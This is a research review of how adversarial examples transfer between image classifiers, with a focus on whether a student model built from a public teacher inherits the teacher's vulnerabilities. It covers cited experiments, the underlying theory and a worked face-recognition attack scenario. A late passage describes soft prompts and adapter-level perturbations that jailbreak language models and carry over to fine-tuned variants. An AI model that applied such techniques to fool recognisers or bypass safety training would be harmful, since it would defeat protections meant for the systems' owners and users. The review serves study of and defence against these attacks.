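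Targeted examples almost never made a second network predict the chosen label, even at the larger size. Liu and colleagues improved on this by crafting each perturbation on several networks at once, using the average of the networks' predicted probabilities. A large proportion of the targeted examples then transferred with their labels. Some also worked on the commercial classifier Clarifai, although the researchers knew neither its training data nor its architecture, and its labels differed greatly from ImageNet's. They did not query it to build a surrogate. This was the closest early work came to the outsider's position, but the target was unrelated to the surrogates.

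### Changing the training data

The five ImageNet classifiers had all learned the same classes, whereas the outsider's teacher and target have no classes in common. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied the overlap in classes and the overlap in images separately in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. Their attacker sees none of the target's outputs and has only one attempt.

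The surrogate and the target had the same architecture, and each was trained on half of a dataset's classes. The two models shared anywhere from very few to all of their classes, and 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images within the shared classes. The amount of training data stayed the same throughout, so it couldn't explain differences between overlap levels. Each combination was run five times with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, and success was measured as the drop in the target's accuracy on the shared classes, in percentage points.

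One would expect success to rise with both kinds of overlap. The correlations were as follows:

| Dataset | Success and shared classes | Success and shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Attackers did better with less of the target's data on CIFAR-10 and with fewer of its classes on CIFAR-100. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for either result. They conclude that neither attackers nor defenders can judge the risk from overlap alone. Results also varied more from run to run when the models shared few classes, which is a problem for an attacker who has only one chance.

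The results are clearer on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which have 100 classes each, than on the two datasets with ten. On both, sharing more images helped the attacker, with a correlation above 0.8. With ten classes in all, each model has only five, so the outcome may depend heavily on which ones they share. On the 100-class datasets, class overlap had the most erratic effect, and Richards and colleagues found a way to remove most of it. At each step, their masked version of PGD hides a random selection of the surrogate's class scores, computes the perturbation, and averages the results over 100 such selections. This keeps the perturbation from depending on one wrong class that the target may lack. With this attack, the number of shared classes hardly mattered on the 100-class datasets, and success rose steadily with the share of common images. An attacker could therefore estimate the worst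 case by testing on another of his own models that shares no images and few classes with the surrogate.

These experiments allowed perturbations with an L∞ size of up to 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is almost five times the usual limit of 16/255, and the attacks would presumably succeed less often at the usual limit.

In those experiments, the two models' images at least came from the same collection. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator on paintings and comics to attack classifiers of photographs. The generator is a network that takes in a picture and produces a perturbation for it in one pass. It learns to push a fixed classifier's output on the altered picture away from its output on the original. This training needs no correct labels, and the pictures needn't belong to any of the classifier's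 classes.

The generators then perturbed 50,000 ImageNet photographs. With an L∞ budget of 10, the generator trained on paintings fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and Inception v3 more than 99.5% of the time, and the one trained on comics did slightly better. With a budget of 7, the comics generator fooled Inception v3 98.9% of the time, compared with 91.0% for a generator trained on ImageNet photographs. These are white-box results, since each generator was trained to fool the classifier it attacked. They show that an attacker who has a model can attack it without the kind of data it was trained on, so the outsider doesn't need faces to attack the public face recogniser.

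*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, retested this attack with a budget of 16 to measure whether its perturbations also fool a second model. Error rates were 95.9% for Inception v3 and 99.2% for VGG-16, but only 38.3% for a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. The benchmark doesn't state which pictures the generator was trained on, so these rates may not be for a generator trained on paintings or comics.

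For a targeted attack, the outsider has the further problem that the surrogate has no class for the finance director. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, solved this problem with a stand-in. They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "spider" or "large vehicle", and gave half to the attacker's models and half to the targets. No class and no training image appeared on both sides. The attack has three steps:

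1. Send some of the surrogate's own training images, unaltered, to the target and record the labels it returns.
2. For the label the attacker wants, find the surrogate class whose images receive that label most often. This class is the proxy. The target might call many of the attacker's insects spiders, for example.
3. Perturb a picture so that the surrogates see the proxy class in it, and use the result on the target.

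For step 3, Inkawhich and colleagues compared attacking the surrogates' final class scores with attacking their internal layers. They crafted each perturbation on two networks at once, with an L∞ budget of 16, and tested it on six target architectures. They also tried the attack from ImageNet classifiers to scene classifiers trained on Places365, which has 365 place categories. The target had classified every original image correctly, and the rates below count only cases in which it gave the perturbed image the label the attacker wanted.

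| Label wanted from the target | Proxy class in the surrogate | Attack on final scores | Attack on internal layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Campsite (Places365) | Mountain tent | 2.0% | 59.5% |

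The attack on internal layers did far better, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary attacks on a teacher's output almost never fooled students with new classes. A good proxy was necessary but didn't guarantee success. Boats, for example, were among the strongest matches for large vehicles but still failed almost every time. Success also depended on the starting picture. With lizards as the proxy, the attack got 84% of monkey pictures classified as snakes, but only 32% of clothing pictures.

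Finding the proxy takes some queries, so this isn't quite a no-box attack. But most of the matches were what a person would expect, and Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that an attentive attacker could guess them. In the firm's case, the outsider could look among the teacher's 2,622 people for someone who resembles the finance director. Causing any error was much easier than causing a chosen one. In the scene experiment, the attack on internal layers caused errors at least 75% of the time for each of the twenty pairs of classes tested.

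### Can an attacker predict what will happen to one picture?

All these results are averages, but an attacker standing in front of a camera has only one picture. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that transfer is therefore much less dangerous than one would expect from the averages. An altered picture fools the target only if one of the target's decision boundaries runs between it and the original. The boundary's position depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and the random starting weights. An outsider may know the first two but not the third, so without the target's parameters he can't know which side of the boundary his picture will fall on. They argue that someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition would find even an 80% chance of success unacceptable, because he would have a 20% chance of being caught.

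One study measured transfer under conditions that favour the attacker. For MNIST, the researchers trained one surrogate (the model used to craft the attack) and 100 targets with the same data, architecture and algorithm, so that only the random starting weights differed. They then altered each of 1,000 images in 100 different ways and counted how many targets each version fooled. On average, a version that fooled the surrogate fooled 8% of the targets, and 2% of the targets gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. For CIFAR-10, with 100 images and a larger network, the averages were 36% and 23%. Hardly any altered image fooled all the targets.

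Changing the surrogate's starting weights also changed the outcome. With the same attack settings, two CIFAR-10 surrogates gave the same results on the targets in 80% of untargeted cases, but mostly because both attacks had failed. Among the examples that fooled at least one target, agreement fell to 27%. A final experiment replaced the target networks for MNIST with random forests, which combine many decision trees. The average success rate rose from 8% to 74%, but an example's success on the networks was only weakly correlated with its success on the forests (0.24). Katzir and Elovici describe the rates in this experiment as targeted, although the 8% is the untargeted average from their first experiment.

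The experiments support the claim that nobody can be certain about a single picture. But many attackers don't need certainty. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, a success is worth G to the attacker and a failure costs him C. On average, the attack pays if

p · G > (1 − p) · C

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacker gains G if it succeeds and loses C if it fails. At p = 0.8, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss when G is more than a quarter of C. At p = 0.36, G has to be nearly 1.8 times C. A spy who would lose years of preparation may decide against the attack, while someone who uploads altered pictures to a website from throwaway accounts loses almost nothing when one fails and can try again. If attempts with different pictures were independent, the chance that at least one of five works at p = 0.36 would be 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89%.

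Katzir and Elovici's data also suggest that an attacker can estimate p, the probability that a picture fools the target, in advance. On MNIST, success depended mostly on the original image. The standard deviation of p between different versions of the same image averaged 0.02, compared with 0.18 over all examples. An attacker who knows the target's data and architecture could train 100 networks, as Katzir and Elovici did, and keep only the pictures that fool most of them. A picture that fools 80 of the 100 has about an 80% chance of fooling the next network trained the same way. The low correlation with random forests shows that the estimate gets worse when the attacker is wrong about the type of model.

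The low averages are partly due to the choice of attack. Katzir and Elovici used a method that moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves each picture very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues also saw poor transfer with such pictures until they enlarged the perturbations.

The objection still matters for an outside attacker who has one attempt and a lot to lose. But it depends on random starting weights that the attacker can't know, and a student that starts from a public teacher has few of those.

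### Transfer rates in 2025 and 2026

Attacks designed for transfer have improved greatly since Liu and colleagues' experiments. Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed more than 100 of them and tested them under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an L∞ budget of 16. For most attacks the surrogate was ResNet-50, and the targets included convolutional networks, transformers and five defended systems. The rates in the table count every error by the target or, for targeted attacks, every time it gave the chosen label. They include examples that failed on the surrogate.

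| Attack crafted on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one gradient-sign step | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Untargeted, ten steps | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Untargeted, ten steps with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Untargeted, OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Targeted, logit attack | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
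| Targeted, L2T | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

Ten plain gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but transferred worse than a single step, because the perturbation fitted the surrogate too closely. Momentum, which carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step, reduces this overfitting. OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark, reduces it much further by combining gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the picture. L2T learns which transformations to combine at each step. Methods that need many gradients take longer to compute, but an attacker running them on his own machine can wait.

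Targeted transfer, which almost never worked with a single surrogate in 2016, now succeeds about 80% of the time between some ordinary networks, but it remains much weaker against defended ones. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, L2T produced the chosen label in 0.2% of cases and OPS in 45.2%. In the untargeted tests, this network had an error rate of about 40% even under weak attacks. Much of that is probably not due to the attacks, since networks trained this way also misclassify many clean pictures. Several newer attacks also did worse than older ones in the benchmark. The explanation given there is that their inventors had compared them with weak competitors.

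A test of whether a student inherits its teacher's vulnerabilities needs a smaller budget or a weaker attack than these results used. If OPS fools an unrelated VGG-16 98.8% of the time, a student of ResNet-50 can hardly be fooled more often, and the experiment would find no effect of the teacher even if there were one. An attacker may find an unrelated public model almost as useful as the teacher, at least when the target's task is as familiar as ImageNet and the budget is this large.

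How the surrogate was trained also affects transfer. *Defense That Attacks* compares standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial examples crafted against them. The study covers 36 architectures, each in both versions, but measures transfer only from eight smaller surrogates to sixteen larger targets. It uses 2,000 ImageNet images, an L∞ budget of 16 and an attack designed to transfer between architectures. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

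| Pictures | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Altered on standard surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Altered on adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected the targets fairly well against examples from standard surrogates, but left them very vulnerable to examples from adversarially trained surrogates. The study suggests that adversarially trained networks rely on the same visible parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so a perturbation that hides those parts from one network also hides them from the others. The training used a perturbation budget of only 2, an eighth of the attack's, so the result may not hold for networks trained against perturbations as large as those in the attack.

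The individual pairs also show an effect of architecture that Liu and colleagues didn't find. Between standard networks, examples from DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of its larger relative DenseNet201 to 8.45%, while examples from a small vision transformer reduced it only to 34.25%. The order was reversed when the target was a large vision transformer, whose accuracy was 33.90% with examples from the small transformer and 53.05% with those from DenseNet121. A student that copies its teacher's weights usually copies the architecture as well, so the teacher's adversarial examples would transfer to it better than to an average network even if it had started from random weights. An independent model used for comparison therefore needs the student's architecture and should be trained on the student's data too.

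## Why a perturbation made for one model works on another

A student should be easier to fool with its teacher's adversarial examples than an independent model would be, and a linear approximation of the loss explains why. When the change to an image is small enough, a model's loss changes almost linearly, so its gradient describes the effect of any such perturbation. Demontis and colleagues used this approximation to calculate how much of an attack's effect transfers from one model to another.

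### The loss to first order

Let g_T and g_S be the gradients of the teacher's and the student's loss with respect to the input, both taken at the same picture x. A perturbation δ changes the student's loss by about

L(θ_S, x + δ, y) − L(θ_S, x, y) ≈ δ · g_S

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The attacker wants to make this as large as possible but doesn't know g_S, so he maximises δ · g_T instead. With an L2 budget, the best choice is the teacher's gradient rescaled to length ε, or δ = ε · g_T/‖g_T‖₂. Substituting this into the formula gives

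rise in the student's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_S‖₂ · cos(g_T, g_S)

An attacker with the student's weights would move along g_S and raise the student's loss by ε · ‖g_S‖₂. The cosine, called the gradient alignment of the two models at x, is therefore the fraction of this white-box effect that remains when the attacker works on the teacher. At 1 the attacker loses nothing by using the teacher, at 0 the attack has no effect to first order, and below 0 it makes the student more confident in the right answer. The other factor, ‖g_S‖₂, depends only on the student. A student with large gradients is vulnerable to attacks made on any surrogate that is reasonably well aligned with it.

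With an L∞ budget, the attacker uses δ = ε · sign(g_T), and the fraction that remains is

g_S · sign(g_T) / ‖g_S‖₁

where ‖g_S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Only the signs of the teacher's gradient matter here. Each entry counts according to its size in the student's gradient, positively if the two signs agree and negatively if they don't.

These formulas assume that both models score the same classes, which the firm's teacher and student don't.

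### An example with four features

For a linear model, the strongest attack can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model with weights w answers "yes" if its score w · x is positive. When the correct answer is "yes", the loss falls as the score rises, so the gradient of the loss with respect to x points opposite to w. If the attacker can change each feature by at most ε (an L∞ budget), the strongest perturbation is therefore −ε · sign(w), as Goodfellow and colleagues noted for logistic regression.

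Take the input x = (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), a budget of ε = 0.6, and a teacher with weights w_T = (3, −2, 1, 1). The teacher's score is 3 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.5) = 2.5. The signs of its weights are (1, −1, 1, 1), so the attacker adds (−0.6, 0.6, −0.6, −0.6) to the input. The scores change as follows:

- Teacher: −0.6 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = −4.2
- Student, with weights w_S = (2, −2, −1, 1): −0.6 × (2 + 2 − 1 + 1) = −2.4
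- Independent model, with weights w_I = (2, 1, −2, 1): −0.6 × (2 − 1 − 2 + 1) = 0

| Model | Score before | Score after the attack on the teacher | Fraction of white-box effect | Score after an attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.5 | −1.7 | 1 | −1.7 |
| Student | 2 | −0.4 | 4/6 | −1.6 |
| Independent model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −3.1 |

The attack fools the student but doesn't affect the independent model, because the changes to the four features cancel out there. The independent model is still vulnerable. It has the lowest score before the attack, and an attacker with its weights could push that score down to −3.1.

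The example also shows why larger perturbations transfer better. A perturbation of size just over 0.36 is enough to change the teacher's prediction, but changing the student's takes one larger than 0.5.

The choice of norm can change the outcome too. If the attacker uses the best L2 perturbation of the same L2 size as the one above, 1.2, the scores fall to about −2.1 for the teacher, −1.1 for the student and −0.4 for the independent model, so all three models misclassify the input. The gradient alignment with the teacher is 0.82 for the student and 0.24 for the independent model. The L2 attack puts most of the change into the first feature, which has the teacher's largest weight and a positive weight in all three models.

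### What the missing training data decide

The student's weights can be written as w_S = w_T + d, where d is everything that training on the private data changed. Here d = (−1, 0, −2, 0). The attack on the teacher lowers the student's score by

ε · (‖w_T‖₁ + d · sign(w_T)) = 0.6 × (7 − 3) = 2.4

The attacker knows the 7 but not the −3, and the unseen data affect the size of the drop only through the −3. Training can't reduce the 7 by more than the total distance it moves the weights. Here the sizes of the changes in d add up to 3, and they reduce the 7 by the full 3 because both changed weights moved against the teacher's sign. Any other student within the same total distance of this teacher would also lose at least 2.4 points. Training would have to move the weights by at least 7 in total to cancel the attack completely.

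The private data also determine the student's score on the original input. If that score had been above 2.4 instead of 2, the attack would have failed. The attacker therefore can't be certain of success even if he knows roughly how far the weights moved.

A photograph has many thousands of pixel values instead of four features, so the effects of weight changes unrelated to the teacher's signs would mostly cancel, as random noise does. If the firm trains only a new last layer, its training photographs determine only how that layer combines values that the attacker can compute himself.

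An attacker targeting an independent model has no known part of it to start from. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) studied two linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same distribution. They proved that if both classify enough of their training data correctly and confidently, there is very probably a single direction that fools both on most of those data. But they construct this direction using points from both training sets. A direction chosen from one classifier's weights alone might not work on the other.

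The example also has a shared direction. If the attacker had raised the third feature by 0.6 instead of lowering it, the scores would have been −0.5, −1.6 and −1.9, and all three models would have been wrong. He could not have learned to do this from the teacher's weights.

### Gradient alignment in trained models

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. The models were support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, neural networks and random forests, with a simpler and a more complex version of each. For most types, they made the simpler version by using stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights and produces a smoother model. They altered 1,000 test images with perturbations of L2 norm up to 5 and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

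The more closely two models' gradients aligned, the more similar the perturbations an attacker would craft on each. The transferred attack's error rate also came closer to the white-box error rate, as the formula predicts. Alignment is quick to measure because it requires only the gradients on unaltered images, without running an attack. An outsider can't measure it without the target's weights, but the firm could do so before it deploys a student, provided both models score the same classes.

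The complexity of both the target and the surrogate mattered. Within each type of model that could be attacked directly, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. The link between gradient size and vulnerability didn't hold across types, since the complex version of logistic regression had the largest gradients of any model but wasn't the most vulnerable.

Simpler models were also better surrogates, even when they were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the many small peaks in a complex model's loss, whose positions depend on the training sample. An attack that reaches one of these peaks in the surrogate's loss may not reach a peak in the target's. To check this, they trained each surrogate on ten different samples and measured how much its loss varied between them. Attacks made on surrogates whose loss varied more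 transferred less well.

That advice applies when the surrogate and target are trained separately. A teacher is usually a large, complex network, so by this measure it would be a poor surrogate for an unrelated model. But a student that starts from the teacher's weights presumably keeps many of the same peaks, so the teacher's complexity would matter much less.

A second test used a detector of malicious Android apps with 5,000 yes-or-no features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but not remove any, so that the malware would still work. The main findings held, except for random forests. On the digits, small perturbations made on almost any surrogate could fool the forests. One tree, for example, decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a pixel value was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel a little,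 so it tends to change the result of at least one such test on each path through a tree. The attack on the malware detector changed only a few features, and the forests withstood it much better.

Deep networks are less regular than the formula assumes. Many are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible inputs into regions and behave linearly within each. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed adversarial examples to this near-linear behaviour. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its gradient-sign adversarial example crosses many regions, significantly more than a path in a random direction, and concluded that this refutes the linear explanation. The gradient can still be a useful guide, because many small changes in it along the path needn't add up to a large one, but it gives no guarantee.

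*TRS* (2021) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer. Both bounds rise with the similarity of the two models' gradients. The gap between the bounds narrows as the models become smoother, so gradient similarity predicts transfer better for smoother models.

More recent work on image classifiers also links similarity to transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an input each classifier is sensitive to under attack. The similarity was close to zero between ordinary classifiers and consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, even with different architectures. Transfer followed the same pattern. Among the adversarially trained classifiers, plain PGD did about as well as OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in the 2026 benchmark. An attacker doesn't need a sophisticated transfer method when two models are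 sensitive to the same parts of an input. The same may be true for a teacher and its student.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

A perturbation made for one model doesn't have to be the best one for another, because many directions work. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, calculated how many. Suppose that an attack succeeds once it has raised the loss by γ, and that g is the model's gradient. To first order, the largest number of mutually perpendicular perturbations of L2 size ε that all succeed is

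k = (ε · ‖g‖₂ / γ)²

rounded down, and at most the number of input features. If the budget allows a rise of five times γ along the gradient, for example, 25 perpendicular directions each achieve a rise of γ. The more such directions two models have, the more likely they are to share some.

Tramèr and colleagues searched for these directions in MNIST networks with an L2 budget of 5 and tested each one on a second network with a different architecture. They also tried random mixtures of the directions they had found.

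| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Source fooled by random mixtures | Target fooled by random mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The numbers of directions are averages per image, and the fully connected source network had more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. The convolutional networks shared only about two directions per image, yet random mixtures of them still fooled the target in most cases.

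They also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of three models: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. Starting from a test image, they moved in a straight line and noted where each model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either, even in random directions. When the support vector machine was the source, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, probably because of how it handled multiple classes.

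The gap between the decision boundaries of two neural networks averaged 0.32 in the adversarial direction, and the first boundary was 1.64 from the image. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. A perturbation of about 2.3 would then reach the second boundary on average, which is less than half the budget of 5. An attack that uses its full budget goes far past the first boundary and can also cross the second.

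Some of this similarity comes directly from the data. Tramèr and colleagues built one perturbation without a model. They took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and shifted each image by an L2 distance of 4 towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. An outsider couldn't build this perturbation for the firm's employees, because he doesn't have their photographs to average.

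Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which adversarial examples don't transfer between two models, even though both are accurate and vulnerable. They first trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but the linear model couldn't compute products and had to rely on the rest of the image.

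Both models were still easy to fool. Flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model, and an ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear one. Neither attack transferred to the other model, and an attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

The unseen data could affect the firm's student in a similar way. If the firm photographed each department against a different wall, the student might learn to rely on the wall, a cue that wasn't useful in the teacher's training. A perturbation that keeps the teacher from recognizing a face might then leave the student's output unchanged. But this depends on how much of the student the firm retrained, because frozen layers can't learn to detect anything new.

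### Features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why models trained separately would come to share weaknesses. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

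where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. Two networks trained on similar data will therefore learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses one of these will mislead both networks.

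Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by training a network on labels that look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class t for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the original class.
3. Perturb the image slightly, with an L2 budget of 0.5, so that the classifier sees class t.
4. Label the perturbed image t. A person would still see the original object and think that the label was a mistake.
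5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new classes chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

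Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Relabeling by a fixed rule is the stricter test. If every dog has the label "horse", a network that learns what dogs visibly look like will classify the dogs in the test set as horses. It can classify any of them correctly only if it has learned from the perturbations, so the perturbations contain features that are also useful on ordinary images.

To link this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images perturbed by the fixed rule, using a ResNet-50 as the original classifier. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This is modest evidence because it covers only five architectures, but it fits the explanation that transfer comes from shared features.

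Wallace (2019) replied in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the experiment was a hidden form of distillation. The wrong labels come from a trained classifier, so they contain information about it, and a new network can recover part of that classifier from its mistakes. To show that the perturbations weren't necessary, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these errors classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

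Wallace trained a network on handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of real digits, and 94.5% when he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the pictures to match the digits.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that their experiment transfers features from one network to another, and say that this was their point. The transfer works between different architectures, so the new network can't simply be recovering the old one's weights. They also argue that if the perturbations contained nothing useful, the new network would have learned nothing useful from them. So the disagreement is mostly about what to call the process. Both accounts imply that a student that learns from a teacher's outputs can acquire features that no person would notice in its training data.

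Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, crafted targeted examples for one ResNet-18 that were designed not to fool ten others. At each step, the attack lowered the loss

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, t the class the attacker wants, y the correct class, and fᵢ the ten other networks. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained one predict t in only 0.8% of cases. Ordinary PGD examples did so in 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new examples, accuracy on the original test set was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD. The examples that didn't transfer had also taught the new network nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues took this as further evidence that transfer comes from shared features.

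*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. An independent model has different weights and so different blind spots, but a student that copies the teacher's weights may inherit the teacher's bugs as well as its features. To test this with Nakkiran's method, an experimenter would craft examples that fool the teacher but not a group of independent models, then try them on the student. If they fooled the student far more often than they fooled a newly trained independent model, the copied weights would be the likely reason.

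Shared origins seem to matter in practice. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended strongly on how the two detectors were related and was strongly associated with shared pretraining. A shared base network mattered more for one type of attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study didn't measure gradients or internal representations, so it doesn't show what the related detectors had in common internally.

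### Attacks on pixels and attacks on internal values

Two networks can use the same features and still store them differently. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) studies networks that have to represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions in such a network can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others. An attacker can combine many of these small side effects to produce a wrong answer. In small artificial networks, the attacks found by projected gradient descent (PGD) closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. When every feature had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

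Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transferred better between networks that had arranged their features in the same way. When the features in the training data occurred independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% did. They proved that the best perturbation of the input is identical for two networks even if one's internal directions are a rotated copy of the other's. They tested the predicted attack patterns in vision transformers, but measured transfer only in the artificial networks. They stress that overlapping features are one of several possible causes of adversarial examples.

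A rotation does matter to an attacker who changes the internal values directly. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, compare the two kinds of attack using a network of the form

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the internal representation, the list of values that the network computes from the input, and w is the final layer that turns these values into a score. A second network computes exactly the same function with a different representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and a final layer Qᵀw that compensates for the difference. Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation.

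A change to the input has the same effect on both networks, since they give the same output for every input. But if the attacker adds δ to the representation, the first network's score changes by w · δ and the second network's by w · (Qδ). For instance, if the second network stored the same values in a different order, an attack designed to raise the first network's seventh value would raise the wrong value in the second.

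If the second network's H-dimensional representation is a random rotation of the first's, the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, or about 3.5% for 512 dimensions.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel perturbations made for one network worked about as well on the others, or slightly less well. Perturbations added to an internal layer rarely transferred, with the partial exception of layer 1, possibly because representations so close to the input had not yet diverged much between networks. The L∞ budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1, which is very large if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the pixel attacks would presumably transfer less well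 at the usual, smaller budgets.

Soft prompts are lists of numbers fed directly into a language model in place of words. In a further experiment, soft prompts that made one model comply with harmful requests mostly failed on separately developed models. But they did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets for up to 800 steps.

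Gupta and colleagues compared the internal representations of these models. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for separately developed models. They also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall structure of two sets of representations and ignores rotations. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions, but some separately developed pairs scored as high as 0.99. Two models can therefore have very similar internal structure without the alignment this attack requires.

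The same distinction may explain a difference between text and image attacks on models that take both. Text that gets one such model to ignore its safety training often works on others, but earlier studies had failed to transfer images with the same effect. Many of these models convert the image into internal values for the language model using an adapter, which each model learns separately. When Gupta and colleagues optimised the adapter's output instead of the image, the attacks transferred.

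A student with copied weights meets the alignment condition from the start. In its frozen layers, Q is the identity matrix, so w · (Qδ) = w · δ for any final layer w, including one the attacker has never seen. If the firm trains the copied layers further, the representations start out identical but may drift apart. Results from the Llama models suggest that they can remain close even when the fine-tuning data differ, although 800 steps is a short run. A student that starts from random weights and learns only to imitate the teacher's outputs is not guaranteed to meet the condition, because it may compute nearly the same function with a different representation. In that case, only perturbations of the input can be expected to transfer.

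The outsider can't directly change the internal values in the firm's network, but he can look for a small change to his own picture that makes the teacher's internal values match those for a photograph of the finance director. The fingerprinting test of Chen and colleagues uses the same method. If the firm froze the copied layers, the student's new layer gives both pictures nearly the same scores, whatever it learned from the staff photographs.

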